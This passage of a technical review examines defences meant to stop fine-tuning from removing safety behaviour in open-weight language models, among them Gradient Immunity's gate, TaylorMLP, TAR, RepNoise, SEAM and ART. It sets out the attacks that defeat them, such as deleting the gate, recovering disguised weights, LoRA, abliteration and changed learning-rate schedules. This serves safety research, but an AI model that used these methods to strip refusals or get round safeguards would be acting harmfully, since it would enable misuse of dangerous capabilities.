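When a fine-tuning attack succeeds, the shared experts may have lost what SEAL trained into them, or they may have kept it while other parameters cancelled their output. Pruning after fine-tuning can't distinguish these cases, because fine-tuning has already changed both the shared experts and the other parameters. Training only the routed experts while SEAL's shared experts stay frozen, and separately training only the shared experts, would distinguish them, but Meng and colleagues ran neither attack.

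The first matters most to a provider that wants to freeze strengthened shared experts and let customers train the rest. If cancellation is as easy as it was with RASET, the freeze would achieve little. A provider that runs the training could use SafeMoE's penalty instead of the freeze or alongside it, but nobody has tested the two together.

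## Can a developer release most of the weights and keep a part out of reach?

In a partially protected release, a developer publishes the weights but tries to keep a small safety component fixed while users train the rest. *Gradient Immunity*, published in August 2026, calls the trainable part W(open) and the protected part W(prot), which correspond to the writable set w and the frozen parameters f.

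Huang, Zeng and colleagues built the component and kept it frozen in their own experiments simply by not training it. They also suggest encrypting it, entangling it with the structure of the rest of the model, or fusing it with later computation at deployment. Encryption and entanglement remain assumptions. For fusion, they describe a preliminary method that trains one new block to imitate part of the component together with the Transformer layer that follows it. They give no figures for how well the new block does this or how hard it is to remove. The component they tested comes after the last Transformer layer, so it has no following layer to fuse with.

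### How the gate works

The component is a gate that is supposed to let the model learn from harmless examples but not from harmful ones. Its first part, the cubic layer, takes the vector h for each token and computes

O(h) = ((hW)hᵀ)h

Here h is a row of numbers, hᵀ is the same numbers as a column, and W is a fixed square matrix. The product (hW)hᵀ is a single number, s, so the layer only multiplies h by s, which changes the length of h but not its direction.

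To construct W, the developer runs harmful examples through the model, collects their vectors and finds directions at right angles to all of them. These directions form the columns of V, and W = VVᵀ. Multiplying h by W keeps only the part of h that lies in these directions, so hW is zero for every vector the developer collected.

Suppose vectors have two numbers and all the harmful ones, such as (3, 0), lie along the first axis. The unused direction is then the second axis, and multiplying by W replaces the first number with zero. For a harmless vector h = (3, 2), hW is (0, 2) and s is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 4. The output is 4h = (12, 8).

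During training, gradients travel backwards from the loss. If G is the gradient with respect to O(h), the gradient with respect to h has three terms, one for each place where h appears in the formula:

(Ghᵀ)(hWᵀ) + (hGᵀ)(hW) + ((hWᵀ)hᵀ)G

With h = (3, 2) and G = (1, 1), the terms are (0, 10), (0, 10) and (4, 4), which add up to (4, 24). For the harmful vector (3, 0), hW is (0, 0), and so is hWᵀ because W is symmetric. Every term contains one of these as a factor, so the gradient is zero for any G, and the layers before the gate receive no gradient from that example.

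The output matrix expects h rather than O(h), so the second part of the gate, the inverse adapter, undoes the rescaling. If y = O(h), then yWyᵀ = s³, and

h = y × (yWyᵀ)^(−1/3)

For y = (12, 8), yWyᵀ is 64, its cube root is 4, and dividing y by 4 gives back (3, 2).

### From exact blocking to a threshold

The condition that blocks the gradient, hW = 0, also makes s and the output O(h) zero. The vectors (3, 0) and (5, 0), for example, both become (0, 0), and no adapter can recover the original vector from that. A gate that blocked harmful examples exactly would therefore also erase the information the model needs to respond to them, even with a refusal.

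Exact blocking can also cover only a limited number of harmful examples, because it runs out of unused directions. Each token of each example adds a vector of 4,096 numbers, and such vectors have at most 4,096 independent directions. Huang, Zeng and colleagues ran out after 13 to 91 harmful examples, depending on the model and dataset.

They therefore build W from the directions that harmful vectors use least. For harmful examples hW is then small but not zero, and the adapter can still recover h. To decide which examples to block, they compute the ratio

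r = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

and set the gradient to zero whenever r is at or below a threshold τ. In the toy example, a threshold of 0.05 would block the second vector below and let the first one through:

| h | hW | s | O(h) | After the adapter | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (0, 2) | 4 | (12, 8) | (3, 2) | 0.55 |
| (3, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) | 0.01 | (0.03, 0.001) | (3, 0.1) | 0.03 |
| (3, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | Cannot be recovered | 0 |

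Huang, Zeng and colleagues attribute the blocking to the cubic layer, but in this approximate version it must come entirely from the threshold. The adapter multiplies the second vector by 100 to restore it, which also enlarges the gradient during backpropagation. If a gradient of (1, 1) arrives from the output matrix, the adapter turns it into roughly (100, −1,967), and the cubic layer's three terms then add up to (1, 1) again. The same happens for any vector the adapter can recover, because the cubic layer and the adapter together return h unchanged, and a function that returns its input also passes gradients back unchanged.

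Only the instruction to set the gradient to zero stops the model from learning. That instruction is in the training software, not in the weights, so someone who runs their own software could leave it out, even if W were encrypted.

### Six settings

Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested the gate on Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B with harmful examples from three datasets. They set τ to the highest ratio among the developer's harmful examples, so that the gate blocked all of them. The last column gives the share of harmless examples that could still train the model:

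| Model and dataset | ASR before attack | ASR after, no defence | ASR after, Antibody | ASR after, gate | Harmless examples let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, JailbreakBench | 4% | 55% | 4% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 5% | 29% | 19% | 5% | 100% |
| Qwen, BeaverTails | 7% | 21.5% | 13.5% | 7% | 79% |
| Llama, JailbreakBench | 1% | 74% | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Llama, HarmBench | 4% | 37% | 13% | 4% | 100% |
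| Llama, BeaverTails | 3.5% | 78% | 7% | 3.5% | 69% |

The attack success rate with the gate is identical before and after the attack in all six settings, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. For JailbreakBench and HarmBench, the attack used the same 100 examples that were used to build the gate. For BeaverTails, the developer's examples included the attacker's. The gate blocked every training example, so the attacked layers received no gradient and their weights did not change. The experiment confirms that the threshold works as programmed, but it doesn't test the gate against other examples, which a real attacker would use.

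There is some evidence that the gate would catch those too. On Qwen and BeaverTails, harmful examples not used to build W tended to have lower ratios than harmless ones. But a developer can't keep adding examples to widen the coverage, because the gate starts to block harmless ones. With the threshold set to block 95% of the harmful examples used to build W, a gate built from about 200 harmful examples let through all the harmless ones, but a gate built from 500 let through only a little over 60%.

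In the BeaverTails rows, between a fifth and a third of the harmless examples would have no effect on training. This could hurt honest users, probably most of all those whose work touches on sensitive topics.

The attack was also mild. It trained only the last five Transformer layers, all of which come before the gate, and its attack success rate on Qwen with BeaverTails was 21.5% without any defence. An attacker could also train the output matrix, which comes after the gate, so its gradients never pass through the threshold. *Safety Anchor*'s defence also acts on the final vector and has the same weakness unless the output matrix stays fixed.

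A higher learning rate can disable the gate without anyone touching the protected component. Huang, Zeng and colleagues kept the threshold fixed and continued training Qwen on data unlike the developer's examples:

| Learning rate | Harmless examples let through | Harmful examples blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 79% | 100% |
| 0.00001 | 78% | 100% |
| 0.00004 (as in the main tests) | 59% | 100% |
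| 0.0003 | 100% | 0% |

At the highest learning rate, training moved the model's vectors so far that W no longer picked out harmful examples. The appendix says the training data was harmless, but the main text describes this test as one in which a few harmful examples escape the gate. If harmless data is enough to cause this shift, an attacker could first train on it at a high learning rate and then train on harmful examples, which would all pass the gate. Huang, Zeng and colleagues didn't try the second step or report whether the model remained useful after the first. Their threat model allows both steps and lets the attacker choose the learning rate.

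### Deleting the gate

Huang, Zeng and colleagues exclude attacks on the protected component itself because they expect these to take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That looks wrong for the gate they tested. The cubic layer and the adapter together return the vector they receive, so deleting both leaves the model's answers unchanged. Their own measurements support this, since the vectors recovered by the adapter always gave the same most likely next token as the original model on 500 harmless examples. Making the adapter more accurate reduces what an attacker loses by removing the gate. Their other reason is that such an attacker could train a separate harmful model instead. This matters only if removing the gate takes a lot of resources, and here it would take a small edit to the code.

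Fusion might make deletion harder, because the fused block would fail without the rescaled vector. But the developer trains that block only to reproduce the right outputs, so an attacker could keep it and compute gradients through it in the ordinary way, without the threshold.

### Disguising the weights

An older idea is to publish numbers that do the same job as the weights without revealing them. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Taylor Unswift*, proposed this to protect ownership and limit misuse. Their method, TaylorMLP, disguises weights in the feed-forward output matrices. In a simplified feed-forward block, a neuron receives a number z, adds an offset b, applies a curved function Act, and multiplies the result by a weight W. Near a reference point z₀, a Taylor series approximates the curve by its height, slope, curvature and so on:

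Act(z + b) ≈ Act(u) + Act′(u)(z − z₀) + ½Act″(u)(z − z₀)² + …, where u = z₀ + b

The developer keeps W and b secret and publishes only the products of W with each coefficient, such as Θ₁ = W × Act′(u) and Θ₂ = W × Act″(u)/2. With enough terms, the model answers almost exactly as before but more slowly. Llama-3-8B took 4.3 times as long per token and Mistral-7B took 8.7 times as long. Wang and colleagues consider the slowdown a benefit because it discourages large-scale unauthorised use.

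The TaylorMLP paper also says that the method prevents LoRA fine-tuning, because LoRA needs the original weights. That can apply only to the disguised matrices, because the attention matrices and the first feed-forward matrix are still public and an attacker can attach adapters to them.

The disguise looks breakable from the published equations. Dividing Θ₁ by Θ₂ cancels W and leaves 2Act′(u)/Act″(u), which depends only on u. The function Act is public, so an attacker can ordinarily solve for u and then calculate W = Θ₁/Act′(u). For example, if the slope at u is 0.5 and Θ₁ is 0.3, W is 0.6. Wang and colleagues call reconstruction infeasible, but they tested only attackers who replaced the hidden weights with random ones and tried to relearn them from data, which is much harder than using the published numbers. On Mistral-7B, these attackers reached an average accuracy of 7.8%, compared with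 46.1% for the original model.

Newer schemes disguise the weights on a user's device and keep the key in a secure area of its processor. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that several of these schemes were weaker than their designers had claimed.

### Split inference, hardware locks and encryption

A developer can also keep the protected part on its own server. In split inference, the user's machine runs some layers, sends the resulting vectors to the server and gets the server's output back. The user can't edit or delete the server's layers, but may be able to imitate them. *SLIP* (2024) divides weight matrices between a trusted and an untrusted machine, and includes a proof that the exchange reveals nothing essential beyond the model's inputs and outputs. The method doesn't stop someone from using those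 inputs and outputs to reconstruct the model.

The position of the withheld layers affects how easily someone can copy them. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps a few layers in a secure environment and lets users fine-tune the rest. In an earlier version, *Position* (2024), an attacker replaces the withheld layers with randomly initialised ones and trains them on the model's answers to about 51,000 queries. When the top layers were withheld, the attacker got a working copy. Withholding the same number of bottom layers gave much better protection and left the model about as easy to customise.

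An attacker could replace a gate placed after the last layer, even if the developer runs it on a server. The replacement wouldn't need to be a faithful copy, as long as it answered harmful requests. Moving the protected layers to the bottom makes them harder to copy, but leaves the upper layers open to training. Lee and colleagues' attack removed nearly all refusals from Llama-3.1-8B with the first 18 layers frozen. Keeping part of the model secret prevents the attacker from changing that part, but not from training the released weights to work around it.

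Casper and colleagues add that attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions of small models, and that little is known about how the effort required grows with the size of the model or the hidden part. Split inference is also slow, because the two machines must communicate for every token.

Hardware locking ties a model to particular devices. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) describes soft locks, which make a model slower or less accurate on other hardware, and hard locks, which make it useless there. One hard lock scrambles the weights with a key derived from the number of clock cycles a graphics processor takes to add numbers repeatedly. An authorised device measures its own key and unscrambles the weights as it runs the model. This key has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, though a developer can combine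 it with others.

Clifford and colleagues say that none of their locks provides security on its own, and their threat model excludes attackers with physical access to an authorised device. A customer who wants to fine-tune away a model's refusals may well own such a device. The locks determine where the model can run, so they limit which parameters an attacker can change only if the attacker lacks an authorised device.

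Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A developer could release an encrypted model and require users to send their inputs to the developer for encryption. In principle this protects every parameter, but Casper and colleagues report that existing software can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. OLMo-2-7B, by comparison, has 7.3 billion. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) also describes the technique as often too slow for language models that must respond quickly.

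Casper and colleagues discuss split inference, hardware locking and homomorphic encryption as intermediate steps, during which a developer can watch for problems before releasing everything. Used this way, these methods protect the model only until the full release. Casper and colleagues don't regard them as open-weight releases in the usual sense, because users can't run the full model independently.

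The same test applies to *Gradient Immunity*. If users can run the whole model on their own machines, they have the gate and can try to remove it. If they need the developer's server or approved hardware, the developer has more control but gives up much of what makes an open-weight release useful.

### Withholding a capability instead of a safeguard

A developer might do better to withhold something the attacker wants. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, publish every weight and withhold only a secret key. The key specifies how to rearrange about 5% of the parameters by swapping attention heads and feed-forward neurons between layers. The model works normally without the key and gains extra abilities with it. Unlike removing a safeguard, deleting or damaging the rearrangeable parameters doesn't give an attacker the extra abilities.

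They trained models of 180 million and 650 million parameters from scratch, because rearranging an ordinary model destroys what it has learned. The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies that it could recall only with the key. An attacker without the key then fine-tuned the whole model on half of the biographies, for up to 100 passes, and recovered none of the other half. Applying part of the key didn't help until the attacker had more than 90% of it.

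These results are encouraging, but invented biographies are an easy case because nobody can infer one person's details from another's. A dangerous skill may be harder to protect, because an attacker with suitable data can teach it to the public model from scratch. El Feghali and colleagues also offer no cryptographic proof, and the sizes of the weights partly reveal which ones the key rearranges. The method suits capabilities that the public model lacks, but it does not stop fine-tuning from removing refusals about things the model already knows.

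## When every parameter is open, can the whole model be hardened?

An attacker with open weights can change every parameter, so the developer's only choice is their starting values.

Choosing which parameter values to release gives the developer limited protection, because settings that make the model answer harmful requests exist for a given architecture whichever values are released. Hardening can only make those settings harder to reach, by lengthening the path from the released values or by making ordinary training unstable along that path. A claim to have hardened a model therefore means little unless it includes the amount of attack effort it covers, such as a number of training steps of a particular kind.

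### RepNoise: turning harmful representations into noise

RepNoise, which Rosati and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on the vectors inside the model. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, give its loss as

loss = loss on harmless data − α × loss on harmful answers + β × noise term

(From here on, "Qi and colleagues" refers to this group, not the one behind the 2023 attacks on Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the lead author is the same.)

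Minimising the loss on harmless data keeps the model useful, and subtracting the loss on harmful answers makes those answers less likely. The noise term is the KL divergence between Gaussian noise and the model's internal vectors on harmful questions and answers. Reducing it scrambles those vectors at every layer, which is supposed to remove the information an attacker's training would build on.

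Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7B-Chat and reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their main tests covered three learning rates, and they noted that higher rates could break the defence.

### TAR: training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents tampering attack resistance (TAR). Unlike RepNoise, this method simulates an attacker, and it does so hundreds of times. It mainly targets knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and its second application is refusal.

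TAR starts from a model with a fragile safeguard. For the biosecurity version, Tamirisa and colleagues first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to map its internal vectors for hazardous biology text to fixed random vectors, much as RepNoise does. They then ran 750 rounds of the following procedure:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps.
2. At several points along the way, measure how confidently the copy predicts the next token of other hazardous text.
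3. Compute the gradient that would make the copy less confident, and apply it to the weights of the original model.
4. In the same update, train the original on harmless data and keep its internal vectors there close to their earlier values.

An exact gradient in step 3 would have to account for how changing the starting weights alters every later attack step. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed shift d from the starting weights θ to the attacked weights θ′ = θ + d, and uses the gradient at θ′ as if it were the gradient at θ. Suppose the attack moves one weight from 1.0 to 0.4, where the defender's loss has a gradient of −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the defender then moves the starting weight from 1.0 to 1.05.

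Step 2 measures confidence with entropy, −Σ p log p, which is largest when every token is equally likely. For Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the maximum is log(128,256), or about 11.8. Tamirisa and colleagues also tried maximising the attacker's own loss, but the model learned to make that loss jump in the first few attack steps, after which it fell again. Entropy eventually stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

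They tested the result with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. The figures after an attack are averages over 26 fine-tuning attacks for biosecurity and 24 for the other two subjects. LLMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge, was the strongest of the four alternatives in all three:

| Subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | LLMU after attack |
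|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

These results were much better than any earlier method had achieved, but accuracy on unrelated subjects fell from 67.3% to 54.7% in the biosecurity version. When Tamirisa and colleagues put a quarter as much weight on resisting attacks, accuracy on unrelated subjects fell only to 62.5%, but the attacks restored biosecurity accuracy to 39.9%.

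TAR's large improvement was on knowledge questions, and it did far less for refusal. In the refusal version, the simulated attackers train on harmful answers, and the defender uses a direct preference optimization loss intended to make the attacked copy still prefer a refusal. Across five full fine-tuning attacks with 541 harmful examples, ASR on HarmBench averaged 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the undefended model and 74.5% for a RepNoise model. Before any attack, TAR made the model more willing to answer harmful requests, with an ASR of 31.4% compared with 14.7% for the undefended model.

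### The simulated attackers set the scope

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biosecurity version against attacks that went well beyond the simulated ones in length but only occasionally in the choice of parameters:

| | Simulated during TAR training | Used in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 6 | 26 |
| Writable set | Every parameter | Every parameter in 24 attacks, a rank-16 LoRA adapter in 2 |
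| Length | 64 steps | 500 steps |
| Optimiser | One | Four |
| Data | Hazardous biology text, sometimes after harmless text | Hazardous text, harmless text, both in sequence, or hazardous text from a collection not used in training |

A safeguard trained against simulated attacks of 64 steps also resisted attacks of 500 steps. When Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps, longer ones produced resistance that lasted longer. But the resistance carried over poorly to attacks that used LoRA. Tamirisa and colleagues describe robustness to LoRA as varying, while Qi and colleagues say that LoRA largely breaks the safeguard, and reproduced the result.

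An average can easily hide such a failure, even though an attacker can choose LoRA every time. Even if both LoRA attacks had restored the full 70.5%, the other 24 attacks would have averaged 32.3%, and including the LoRA attacks would have raised the average by only about three points.

A defence that withstands full fine-tuning can still fail against LoRA, even though a LoRA attacker trains far fewer parameters. TAR failed this way because its training made it hard to attack the model through particular sequences of parameter updates, and LoRA used a different one.

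Tamirisa and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of this dependence. An early version of TAR failed against attacks that combined harmless and hazardous text in sequence. These attacks restored biosecurity accuracy to 58.7% when they were left out of the simulations, but only to 29.7% when they were included. Including them also lowered the average accuracy over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses, which is true of the weaknesses developers know about.

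In an MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) tested TAR against both full fine-tuning and LoRA. TAR made tampering harder, but the same attack succeeded from some initialisations and failed from others.

One response is to simulate LoRA attackers instead. AntiDote, by Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, trains a second network to generate malicious LoRA adapters for the model it defends. AntiDote is also meant to resist full fine-tuning, so the resistance learned against LoRA attacks must carry over to attacks that change every parameter.

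### The re-evaluation of December 2024

Qi and colleagues attacked the RepNoise and TAR models that their developers had released, keeping to the original threat models and using only fine-tuning. Small changes to the tests overturned many of the results.

The original RepNoise tests always presented the harmful examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack with five random seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack. They also repeated three of the original biosecurity attacks on TAR. The original paper had reported that two of these failed completely and one restored accuracy to about 45%, but the best of five runs exceeded 60% for all three.

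The reported figures were within the range of the new ones, so nobody had misreported them. But an attacker can try more than once, so a single run is a poor guide to what they can achieve. If an attack works 30% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

Qi and colleagues next replaced the developers' training code with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face. With the same data and settings, the attack on RepNoise now consistently left the defended model as harmful as the undefended one. Attacks on TAR also became more stable and generally more successful. A mistake in the original attack code partly explains the RepNoise result. That code trained the model to predict the prompt and the meaningless padding after each answer, as well as the answer.

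Another problem with the RepNoise tests was that 75.3% of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model. On new data without this overlap, which included 699 test questions, the defended and undefended models again did not differ significantly.

One of the original attacks on TAR gave erratic results. Qi and colleagues kept the same data and number of steps but made the learning rate rise more slowly at the start and fall gradually afterwards. The attack then restored most of the biosecurity accuracy every time, with the same amount of computation, about 8.8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

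They chose a gentler start to the attack after looking at why TAR worked. The gradients in the first few steps of the original attack were very large, and the resulting updates seemed to wreck the model. TAR's protection may therefore depend on unstable training, which the gentler start avoids.

A hardened model's measured accuracy can change with the prompt template. The first TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released scored 24.0% on the biosecurity questions in the standard format. Adding only the beginning-of-text token raised this to 39.8%, without any fine-tuning. Accuracy exceeded 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama 3's chat format and read the full answers instead of comparing the model's scores for the four answer letters.

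This last figure needs some caution because *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the same test. A result in the forties could come partly from shortcuts like this, but they can't explain the scores above 60% after fine-tuning.

A corrected TAR model no longer had the weakness to prompt formats, but it was badly damaged in other ways:

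| Test | Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |

When asked what microbiology is, the hardened model produced unrelated words and code fragments in several languages. Although it was built to be safer, it answered other kinds of harmful requests more often than the original model did, perhaps because the additional training had weakened its tendency to refuse.

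Qi and colleagues also propose testing whether a defence has removed knowledge or only hidden it by training the model on data that doesn't contain the knowledge and checking whether the knowledge comes back. Both defences failed this test. RepNoise lost much of its effect after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. The TAR-protected model largely recovered its biosecurity accuracy after training on the data that TAR's developers had used to preserve ordinary abilities.

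Qi and colleagues tested two defences and concede that these may still make attacks harder in some cases and that later versions could be stronger. They conclude that developers should make more modest claims and do more testing. A single evaluation can easily miss settings like the ones they changed, so Hossain and colleagues built systematic sweeps over such settings into TamperBench.

### What TAR's developers replied

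Tamirisa and colleagues accepted most of the criticism in a later version of their paper. They traced the prompt-format weakness to the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, which contained a lot of the biology the model was supposed to lose. They cleaned the data and trained new models.

They also found why their own tests had missed the effect of random seeds. A software library had overridden the seeds they set, so the test attacks presented the data only in orders that the simulated attackers had already used. After fixing this, they saw the same variability as Qi and colleagues in attacks of 1,000 steps. In attacks of 500 steps, however, TAR held up consistently across different data orders against nearly all attackers.

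The two groups' findings are therefore compatible, and the claim is much narrower, having gone from resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps in the original paper to hundreds in the current version. An attacker can double the length of a 500-step attack with little extra compute, since Qi and colleagues ran 1,000 steps on four GPUs. The revised tests also omit the gentler learning-rate schedule that Qi and colleagues found very effective.

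Tamirisa and colleagues now say that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance. They also acknowledge that if honest users include hazardous material in their training data by accident, the model may perform poorly even on ordinary tasks. Training on clean economics texts raised accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while biosecurity accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

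### SEAM: making harmful training damage the model

TAR damages the model's ordinary abilities as a side effect. SEAM, a 2025 defence, uses such damage as a deterrent. Training the model on harmful data is meant to leave it useless for any task.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, from May 2026, describes how this works. Let g(harm) be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g(ok) the gradient on harmless data. SEAM trains the model to minimise

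cosine similarity of g(harm) and g(ok) − log(loss on harmful answers) + λ × loss on refusals

The cosine similarity is −1 when the two gradients point in opposite directions. An attacker's update changes the weights by −η × g(harm), where η is the learning rate, and this changes the loss on harmless data by approximately

−η × g(harm) · g(ok)

Suppose the gradients have lengths 2 and 3 and a cosine similarity of −0.5. Their dot product is −3, so an update with η = 0.01 raises the loss on harmless data by 0.03. If this continues, each step towards harmful answers also makes the model worse at harmless tasks. The logarithm term makes harmful answers less likely to begin with, and training on refusals keeps the model's responses stable.

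The approximation holds for small steps near the released weights. As the attack proceeds, both gradients change and may not stay opposed. An attacker who wants a useful model could also add harmless training data to counteract the damage.

### Attacks that involve no training

TAR and SEAM both assume that the attacker follows gradients. The May 2026 study tried abliteration and prefilling (supplying the answer's first words), which use none, so SEAM's trap has nothing to act on. These are the ASRs for abliteration on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the rate before the attack first in each pair:

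| Benchmark | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

The range given earlier runs from 16%, for TAR on a smaller Llama model, to 96%, for SEAM on AdvBench. The study's abstract puts the starting rates below 10%, but the TAR model answered 29% of HarmBench requests before the attack. Prefilling alone had little effect on the 8B models.

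The attack success rates (ASRs) here are higher than a single edited model would produce, because the researchers made 96 differently edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. When they used only the version that did best on separate prompts, the ASR on BeaverTails was 58% for SEAM but 6% for TAR, barely above TAR's starting rate. With ten versions, the rates were 70% and 15%. An attacker with the weights can try many versions, but someone has to pick out the useful answers.

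SEAM evidently gives very little protection against this attack. TAR appears to do better, but it is unclear by how much. The study reports an attack success rate against TAR on HarmBench of 33% in one comparison and 77% in another that describes the same search. TAR also reduced the model's general knowledge score from 68.0% to 47.4%, and this damage alone may make the model worse at writing harmful answers.

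As a remedy, the researchers propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which follows the same plan as TAR but simulates an edit instead of fine-tuning. At each step, ART finds the layer where removing the refusal direction makes harmful answers most likely and applies that edit to a copy of the model. It then adjusts the original weights so that the edited copy is less likely to give such answers. ART also trains the unedited model on refusals.

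On Gemma3-1B, ART reduced the ASR after abliteration from 93% to 49% when applied alone, from 80% to 64% on top of SEAM and from 76% to 55% on top of TAR. Applied alone, it also caused the model to refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. A separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared abliteration with fine-tuning, using requests from BeaverTails:

| Defence | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after abliteration |
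|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART helps against the attack it simulates but does nothing against fine-tuning, while roughly the opposite is true of TAR. Combining them gives some protection against both attacks, but still lets through 43% and 67% of harmful requests. SEAM hardly reduced harmful answers even after fine-tuning, which it was designed to resist. The researchers trained their own version of SEAM on the data used for TAR, so the original version might do better.

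### Leaving the knowledge out

According to the May 2026 study, these defences are vulnerable because the model still has the harmful knowledge it acquired in pretraining, so an attacker only needs to draw it out. O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning such knowledge in the first place. They removed biology text that could help someone make a biological weapon from the training data, then pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

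Their filter first finds documents containing at least two terms from a list they compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents. The strictest version discards every matching document, which removed 8.4% of the main pretraining documents. A more selective version passes some matches to a small classifier, which filters them further. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model and did not noticeably reduce its general abilities.

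O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. The filtered models resisted it better than models with circuit breaking, a defence applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal vectors on harmful text. The filtered models also passed the test that Qi and colleagues had proposed. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

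Ten thousand steps is 20 times as many as in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, but their batches were larger, so the ratio in training sequences is only five to one (160,000 to 32,000). The models and test questions also differ. More importantly, filtering doesn't simulate an attacker, so it can't overfit to a particular training method. Whichever parameters attackers train, they have to teach the model the knowledge that was filtered out.

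Attackers can also supply the filtered-out information in the request. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, each with a paper abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held when an attacker fine-tuned the model and then asked the questions with the abstract attached.

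None of this protects refusal in general. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse them, and measured their knowledge of one field, dangerous biology. If a developer trained such a model to refuse, a fine-tuning attack could presumably remove the refusals as easily as from any other model, leaving the attacker with a model that complies with requests but knows little about that field. For many of the requests that safety training covers, developers can't defend a model by withholding knowledge. For example, a filter strict enough to stop a model from writing fraudulent business letters would also stop it from writing honest, persuasive ones.

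## How should a defence's claim be tested?

Qi and colleagues overturned several results for RepNoise and TAR by reordering the training data, switching to a standard trainer or changing the prompt format. An attacker can try such changes too, so a developer should look for the ones that break a defence before claiming that it works. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to automate that search.

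### Forty attempts at each attack

They attacked 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, some of which had built-in defences. The nine attacks differ in what they change and in their data:

| Attack | What it changes | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful full fine-tuning | Every parameter | Harmful requests with answers |
| Harmful LoRA | Adapters on all attention and feed-forward matrices | The same |
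| Multilingual fine-tuning | Every parameter | The same, in French |
| Jailbreak-tuning (three versions) | Adapters | The same, with jailbreak wording added |
| Harmless full fine-tuning | Every parameter | Text from books |
| Harmless LoRA | Adapters | Text from books |
| Embedding attack | No weights, only 20 extra vectors added to the request | None |

The eight attacks that train the model use 1,350 examples each. A search program tried each of these attacks 40 times on each of the 21 models, varying the learning rate, the number of steps, the prompt format and, for adapters, the rank, for a total of 6,720 training runs. The embedding attack ran with one fixed setting, because each run takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run.

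A grading model scores each reply with a rubric called StrongREJECT. It records whether the reply refuses (1 or 0) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, from 1 to 5:

harm score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

A reply that complies and gets ratings of 4 and 5 scores 7/8, or 0.875. From each set of 40 attempts, Hossain and colleagues discarded those that made the model lose more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They kept the most harmful of the rest.

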